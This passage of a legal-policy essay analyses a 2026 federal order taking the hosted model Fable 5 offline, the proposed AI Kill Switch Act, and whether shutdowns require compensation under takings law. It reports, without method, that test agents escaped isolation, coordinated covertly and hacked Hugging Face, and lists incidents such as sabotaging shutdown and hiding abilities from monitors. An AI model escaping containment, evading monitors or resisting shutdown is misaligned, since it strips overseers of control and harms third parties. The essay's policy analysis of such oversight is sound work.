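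On this analysis, the department's safest option was to bar Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the weights. That would not have stopped any customer from using Fable 5, and it might have kept out researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to people abroad who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. The bill is good evidence of this but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. Even if the bill became law, the department would first have to make the model a controlled item.

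The president also has emergency powers over foreign economic dealings, which the Treasury has used to restrict some cloud services for Russia. Those powers do not cover "informational materials", an exception meant to protect the free exchange of ideas. Legion argued that the exception applied to Fable 5.

### How far a court could review the order

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from that review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, though the latter argument rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the Commerce Department had no authority to put it on an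 export blacklist over alleged forced labor. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that officials clearly violated a specific limit in the statute.

Legion sued in the same circuit. It alleged that the order exceeded the export-control and emergency-powers statutes and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The exemption was an obvious obstacle to the Administrative Procedure Act claim. On the statutory claims, Legion might have needed to show that the law clearly excludes remote use, which is harder than showing that the department's reading is strained.

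Legion also had to show that the government had caused its loss. This was easier because Lutnick's letter applied directly to its Canadian developers. A customer with only American staff would have faced the objection that Anthropic had chosen to cut it off, though the customer could answer that the government should have foreseen that choice. Lawfare takes a similarly broad view of who can sue over licenses for chip sales to China, arguing that competitors, cloud providers and American chip buyers could all trace their losses to the government's terms.

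Legion dropped the case after access returned, so no judge decided the issues it raised. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

### Who could see the evidence

Lutnick gave no specific reasons in his letter, which became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on June 16. Anthropic says officials first described the jailbreak to it orally. The company had also reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order, and over the next two weeks it examined the evidence with Amazon and the government.

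Customers had no such opportunity. Legion had to challenge a national security judgment without knowing the facts behind it. The four House members asked for the technical evaluations and offered to attend a classified meeting if the department could not discuss them openly.

In the criminal trials over DNA software, a vendor's trade secrets kept defendants from checking the evidence against them. With the Fable 5 order, the government withheld the evidence, and Anthropic published more about the flaw than officials did. Anthropic's trade-secret rights were no obstacle to an independent review, because the company could choose to share what it knew about its own model.

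### Why the owner's rights did not keep Fable 5 running

Trade-secret law gave Anthropic no grounds to object to the order, as is true of any shutdown order. Officials even shared a trade-secret owner's aim of keeping valuable technology away from outsiders. Computer misuse law did not help either, because officials never entered Anthropic's systems. They sent a letter to the company, whose staff were entitled to switch off the model.

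Anthropic could have argued that the order took its property without compensation, or deprived it of property without due process, which normally means notice and a chance to respond. The due-process argument looks stronger, because the company received no specific reasons and had to act the same evening. But courts let the government act first in a real emergency and hear the owner afterward, so the argument would have depended largely on whether this kind of jailbreak was a real emergency.

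Anthropic did not sue over the order and raised neither claim. Legion came closer to a property argument when it asserted a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, but MLex lists only the three statutory claims. A customer's contract would be a weak basis for a takings claim because Anthropic's terms let the company withdraw access. A later bill in Congress more directly raises the question of whether the government must pay for stopping a model.

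Anthropic had good reasons to comply even though it disagreed. Willful violations of the export-control act carry up to 20 years in prison, and the government might have counted each foreign user as a separate violation. The company had also filed confidentially to go public, with a valuation above $900 billion, and investors would not have welcomed a criminal case. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and expected to resolve it quickly. While Legion was suing, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working toward a solution, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

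Anthropic also could not easily deny that officials should have such a power, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment. The company objected to the procedure, and wanted a power set out in statute, with a fair and transparent process grounded in technical facts.

The episode is strong evidence against the view that ownership shields a model from shutdown in practice. One of the world's most valuable companies switched off its newest product within hours, on doubtful legal authority, and its property rights gave it no way to delay. The episode is weaker evidence about the law, because the company obeyed and negotiated, so no judge decided whether it was protected.

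### Where a similar order might fail

Anthropic had unusual reasons to settle. It was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and its relations with the government had only partly recovered. A developer without an upcoming share sale might have gone to court over the weekend, especially if officials had shown no interest in talks. Anthropic would have had much more reason to sue over a permanent ban than over one it expected to end within days.

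The order worked quickly because Fable 5 is a hosted model. It would have done little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The export rules also generally exclude published software, so the department would have had a weaker claim to control later downloads.

The threat remains for hosted models. Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus that the government could take similar action again, and that this could damage the company's reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

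## The AI Kill Switch Act and whether a shutdown must be paid for

The Commerce Department had to stretch an export law to take Fable 5 offline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would explicitly authorize the Homeland Security Secretary to order such a shutdown. It would also give developers a clearer way to challenge the order but does not mention compensation. Under existing case law, a developer would probably receive no compensation for a short shutdown in a real emergency. It would have a better claim if the government took over the model or destroyed it.

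### What prompted the bill

Representatives Ted Lieu of California, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the agents without knowing where they came from.

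The sponsors also had Fable 5 in mind. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate over kill switches is misguided. He said AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Companies can still switch off the models they host, as Anthropic did within hours. For those models, the bill would mainly change who has the legal power to order a shutdown. But OpenAI's agents had reached computers that OpenAI did not control, so switching off a model at its source may not undo everything it has started.

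The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. The Senate blocked a similar bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, in September. If Lieu's bill lapses, he will be well placed to revive it, because Democrats won both chambers in November and then elected him to their fourth-ranking post in the House.

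### Which systems and incidents it covers

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. It exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

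The revenue test could exclude the newest models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. Officials could argue that it was a new version of Claude, which had substantial revenue, but the bill does not say whether to count each version separately. The Secretary could fix this in the yearly update of the definitions that the bill requires.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

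- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

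None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. Officials could argue that the test legally ended when the agents reached the open internet, but they would still have to show that the bill covers a model the company has not yet offered to anyone.

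The June order against Fable 5 would be even harder to justify under the bill, because nobody had reported that attackers were using the jailbreak Amazon found. The sponsors' office says the bill addresses both episodes, but on a strict reading it might not have authorized a shutdown in either.

Suppose instead that attackers use a hosted model to break into hospitals. The Secretary could act once the damage reached $100 million or ten patients had died, which would be very late. To act sooner, she could argue that the model was pursuing a goal its developer never intended. The developer would answer that the goal was the attackers' and the model only followed instructions. If her reading prevailed, almost any serious misuse would count as a loss of control.

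### What the Secretary could order

Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. In an emergency, the Secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

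The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but only when writing the general rules on shutdown capability. Those rules could provide for slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving hospitals to an earlier version. The emergency clause does not include this duty, so a hospital that lost access to a model for reading scans would have to rely on the broader requirement of proportionality.

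After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (automatic records of how the system ran), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and leaves the company's most valuable property intact. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and could also subpoena documents and testimony.

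Under the bill, trade secrets would not excuse a company from any of this, but the nonpublic information it submits would be exempt from federal, state, local and tribal public-records laws. Outsiders might therefore never learn why a model was dangerous, although the Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the order.

The emergency clause sets no time limit and no test for allowing the model back online. By comparison, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue some emergency orders under the Clean Air Act without first going to court, but they last no more than 60 days. Similar gaps are common in AI governance. Perez examined forty instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully explained when a system could resume.

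### How a developer could fight an order

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If she did not decide within five days, the bill would treat the request as denied. The company would also have 60 days from the order to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. That would put it in a better position than Anthropic was in June, when export-control law exempted the order it faced from the usual form of court review. The bill does not give customers like Legion LegalTech the same right to seek review.

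A company that lacked the required shutdown capability could face a fine of up to $2 million a day. Violating the emergency provisions could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. The Secretary could impose either fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

The higher fine would deter some companies more than others. A model earning $2 billion a year brings in about $5.5 million a day, so its owner would lose money by defying an order if the Secretary imposed the full fine. A model earning more than $7.3 billion a year brings in over $20 million a day. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue its owner, and a judge could then order the owner to comply.

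The bill also does not count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exception could let a company whose off switch failed during an emergency avoid a fine by repairing the switch four weeks later.

### Why the bill's silence does not rule out payment

An owner who thinks the federal government has taken its property can usually sue for compensation under the Tucker Act of 1887, even if the statute that authorized the taking does not mention compensation. The owner sues in the Court of Federal Claims and normally has six years to do so.

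As in the Monsanto case, a takings claim would rarely stop the government from acting, because this remedy is available. A developer that wanted its model back online would have to argue that the Secretary had exceeded her powers or acted disproportionately. It could seek compensation separately, but a court might not decide that claim until the model was obsolete.

### Property destroyed in an emergency

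The Supreme Court has long allowed governments to destroy some private property without paying for it to protect other people. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that could spread a fungal disease to nearby apple orchards. The state paid nothing for the loss of the standing trees. The Court held that Virginia could destroy one kind of property to save another that was more valuable to the public.

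*United States v. Caltex* (1952) concerned oil companies' terminals in Manila that American soldiers blew up as Japanese troops approached. The government paid for the fuel and equipment the army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. The Court upheld the refusal because the army had destroyed the terminals to keep them from the enemy when an attack was imminent.

A model that is hacking hospitals resembles the cedars, because the owner's own property is spreading the harm. The government's case is easier in one respect, because a shutdown would stop the model without destroying its weights. The comparison with *Caltex* is weaker unless the danger is immediate, as it was when an army was about to capture the fuel terminal. It would not fit a fear that a model might someday help an attacker.

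The emergency rule has uncertain limits. In *Baker v. City of McKinney*, police in Texas badly damaged a woman's house while trying to capture a fugitive. A federal appeals court held that the US Constitution did not require the city to pay, because officers had needed to act to prevent imminent harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, called the scope of any such exception an important unresolved question. The rule might not apply if an official shut down a model because of a mistaken report.

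### Closing a mine and taking one over

Two wartime cases about mines more closely resemble a shutdown order. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close to free resources for mining copper, which was scarce. It did not take possession of the mines, and the Supreme Court held that it owed the owners nothing. When the government took possession of coal mines to prevent strikes, the Court found a taking that required payment. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum about the TikTok ban, uses these cases to distinguish wartime restrictions on property from physical seizures.

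An order to stop running a model is like the order to close the gold mines. If officials seized a developer's servers and ran the model for the government's purposes, the coal case would help the developer. Copying the weights for an investigation would fall between the two, since the developer would still have its own copy and could go back to selling access.

*TakeTok* argues that companies should expect national security restrictions, even a complete ban, and so usually have no claim to compensation. It relies partly on *Mugler v. Kansas*, an 1887 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Kansas to ban beer production without paying a brewer. The argument is persuasive for a product that the government has good evidence is dangerous. But if companies must expect any restriction that officials call a security measure, the government could avoid paying compensation by using that label.

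Congress could clarify developers' expectations in advance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recommends that regulators define what "entitlement" an AI laboratory has to develop a model and when that entitlement begins. The recommendation concerns due process, but it also matters for takings. A developer that released a model after Congress passed the Kill Switch Act could hardly claim that an emergency shutdown had upset its reasonable expectations.

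### Why temporary bans usually go unpaid

In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court considered two consecutive bans on building around Lake Tahoe, lasting a total of 32 months. Landowners argued that the government automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land during that period. The Court disagreed because the land would recover its value when the bans ended. It said courts should instead apply the *Penn Central* factors to the property as a whole, including its future use. It added that bans lasting more than a year deserve special skepticism.

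A frontier model recovers less of its value after a ban than a building plot does. Land on Lake Tahoe is still desirable after a 32-month ban, while a model offline for that long would be several generations behind its competitors. The model's developer could fairly argue that a court should measure the ban against the model's short commercial life. But a ban of a few weeks would take up only a small part of that life.

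### What Cedar Point and Darby add

Owners have a stronger claim to compensation when the government makes them let other people onto their property. In *Cedar Point*, union organizers could enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, and the Supreme Court found a taking even though the access was intermittent. A shutdown order does the opposite by cutting off users' access to the model.

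The bill's on-site inspections involve entry, so a developer might cite *Cedar Point* against them, but the decision itself weakens that objection. The Court wrote that the government may generally require owners to admit health and safety inspectors as a condition of a permit or another benefit. H.R. 9917 does not set up a permit system, so it does not fit this rule exactly. But the Court also said that traditional limits on property rights, such as the power to deal with a public nuisance, do not become takings just because officials enter the land.

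*Darby Development v. United States* (2024) is more useful to developers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) temporarily stopped landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent. The Supreme Court concluded in 2021 that the agency had probably exceeded its powers. Landlords sued for compensation, and the government argued that it could not owe any for an order Congress had never authorized.

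The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews federal takings claims, voted two to one to let the lawsuit proceed. It held that the CDC had acted within the normal scope of its duties and had tried in good faith to apply the statute, which was enough for a takings claim. It also held that forcing landlords to keep housing tenants they could otherwise evict could be a physical taking under *Cedar Point*, even though the order was temporary and responded to an emergency. The ruling did not award the landlords any money.

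The part of *Darby* about physical takings does little to help a developer, because a shutdown order does not force the developer to serve anyone. The part about authority could matter a great deal. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a doubtful reading of export law. If Anthropic sued for compensation, the government might not be able to defeat the claim by conceding that he had exceeded his authority. Anthropic would still have to show that a suspension of less than three weeks was a taking at all.

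### What 19 days offline would cost

A hypothetical model earns $2 billion a year. If the government stops it for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was offline, its owner loses roughly $104 million in revenue, or 5 percent of the annual total. The table also shows the losses from longer stops, and how the percentages change if a better model replaces this one after nine months.

| Length of stop | Lost revenue | Share of one year's revenue | Share of revenue over nine months |
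|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | $104 million | 5% | 7% |
| 90 days | $493 million | 25% | 33% |
| Nine months | $1.5 billion | 75% | 100% |

The actual loss could be smaller or larger. Some customers would switch to the company's older models and keep paying, while others would leave for a competitor and never return. The company would spend less on electricity but might still owe rent on any chips it leased.

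A loss of 5 or 7 percent is very unlikely to support a takings claim. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), a dispute over rules for subsidized housing, the Federal Circuit held that a loss of about 18 percent was not enough. It noted that the trial judge knew of no case of a court finding a taking when property lost less than half its value. On that approach, the owner's claim would probably fail even after a 90-day stop. A nine-month stop would wipe out the model's commercial life and give the owner a serious argument, unless the danger had lasted as long.

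Even an owner who wins in court might not recover the full $104 million. Courts usually award the market value of what the government took, which for a temporary taking is often a fair rent, and they generally do not add lost profits.

### Deleting a model permanently

An order to delete the weights would be far more severe. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a paper on copyright, calls deletion "an exceptionally harsh remedy" because it throws away all the computing that went into training. A company that only has to store the model might later get permission to use it again, but after deletion it would have to train a new one, although it would still have its data and know how to do so.

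The total-loss test may not guarantee compensation for deletion, because the Supreme Court developed it for land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court warned owners of personal property to expect that new regulations may make their property worthless. In the Massachusetts tobacco case, Judge Juan Torruella thought the test applied only to land, as Musser explains. The government could also compare a dangerous model to the diseased cedars. That argument would be weaker if storing the model safely would have removed the danger, because the government would not have needed to destroy it.

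The FTC has already made companies delete models without paying them. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the photos from deactivated accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos and videos.

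The government then settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022. The company and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The government alleged that they had collected children's personal information without properly notifying parents and getting their consent. The companies agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, delete the information and destroy any models or algorithms derived from it.

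These settlements show that a company's ownership of a model may depend on how it obtained the data. Everalbum had paid for the engineering and could have treated its models as trade secrets, but it still had to delete what it had built from photos it allegedly had no right to use. Without this remedy, a company could collect data illegally, delete it when caught, and keep most of the benefit in the trained model.

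The settlements are weaker evidence of what the FTC could impose on an unwilling company. Both companies consented, so no court had to decide whether deletion was proportionate or a taking. A frontier developer would have much more reason to fight. It would argue that destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars was excessive if the unlawful data made up a tiny part of the training set. The FTC would also have trouble confirming that no copy remained.

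The settlements also do not support deleting a model just because it is dangerous, since they concern how a company built its model. The Kill Switch Act concerns a model's behavior and would require the company to keep the weights.

### Whether the cost would make officials hesitate

If a court awarded compensation for a federal shutdown of a model, the money would normally come from the permanent Treasury fund that pays most court judgments against the United States, not from the agency's budget. The Secretary would not be personally liable, because a takings claim is against the government. Any payment would probably come years later, after a lawsuit that the developer would likely lose if the shutdown had been brief.

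A shutdown could be worth its cost even if the government had to pay all the lost revenue. The $104 million cost of the 19-day stop is close to the $100 million in damage that counts as a covered incident under the bill, so preventing one more incident of that size would offset almost all of the cost. The calculation is harder when a model has concealed an ability but has not yet hurt anyone, because officials would have to weigh a definite loss against an uncertain danger.

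The limited evidence suggests that other obstacles to a shutdown matter more than compensation. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where someone could have stopped it, either the legal authority or the technical means was missing. The study did not test whether officials feared having to pay. In June, the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release and gave no sign of concern about compensation.

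State and local officials have more reason to worry, since the federal fund does not pay judgments against them. A small Montana county that ordered a company to stop using a model might have to compensate the company and pay its legal fees. Officials there might wait for more evidence before acting, even if their lawyers expected to win.

If the government never has to pay for a shutdown, officials may order one too quickly, because the developer and its customers bear the whole cost of a mistake. Developers may also report problems more slowly. The bill gives them 15 days to report a covered incident, and a company that expects to lose $5.5 million a day has a reason to wait until the deadline.

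Congress could reduce both risks by deciding in advance who pays. It could deny compensation when a covered incident really occurred, and offer a capped amount when the Secretary acted on evidence that turned out to be wrong. The developer would still have to switch the model off at once, but could dispute compensation after the emergency.
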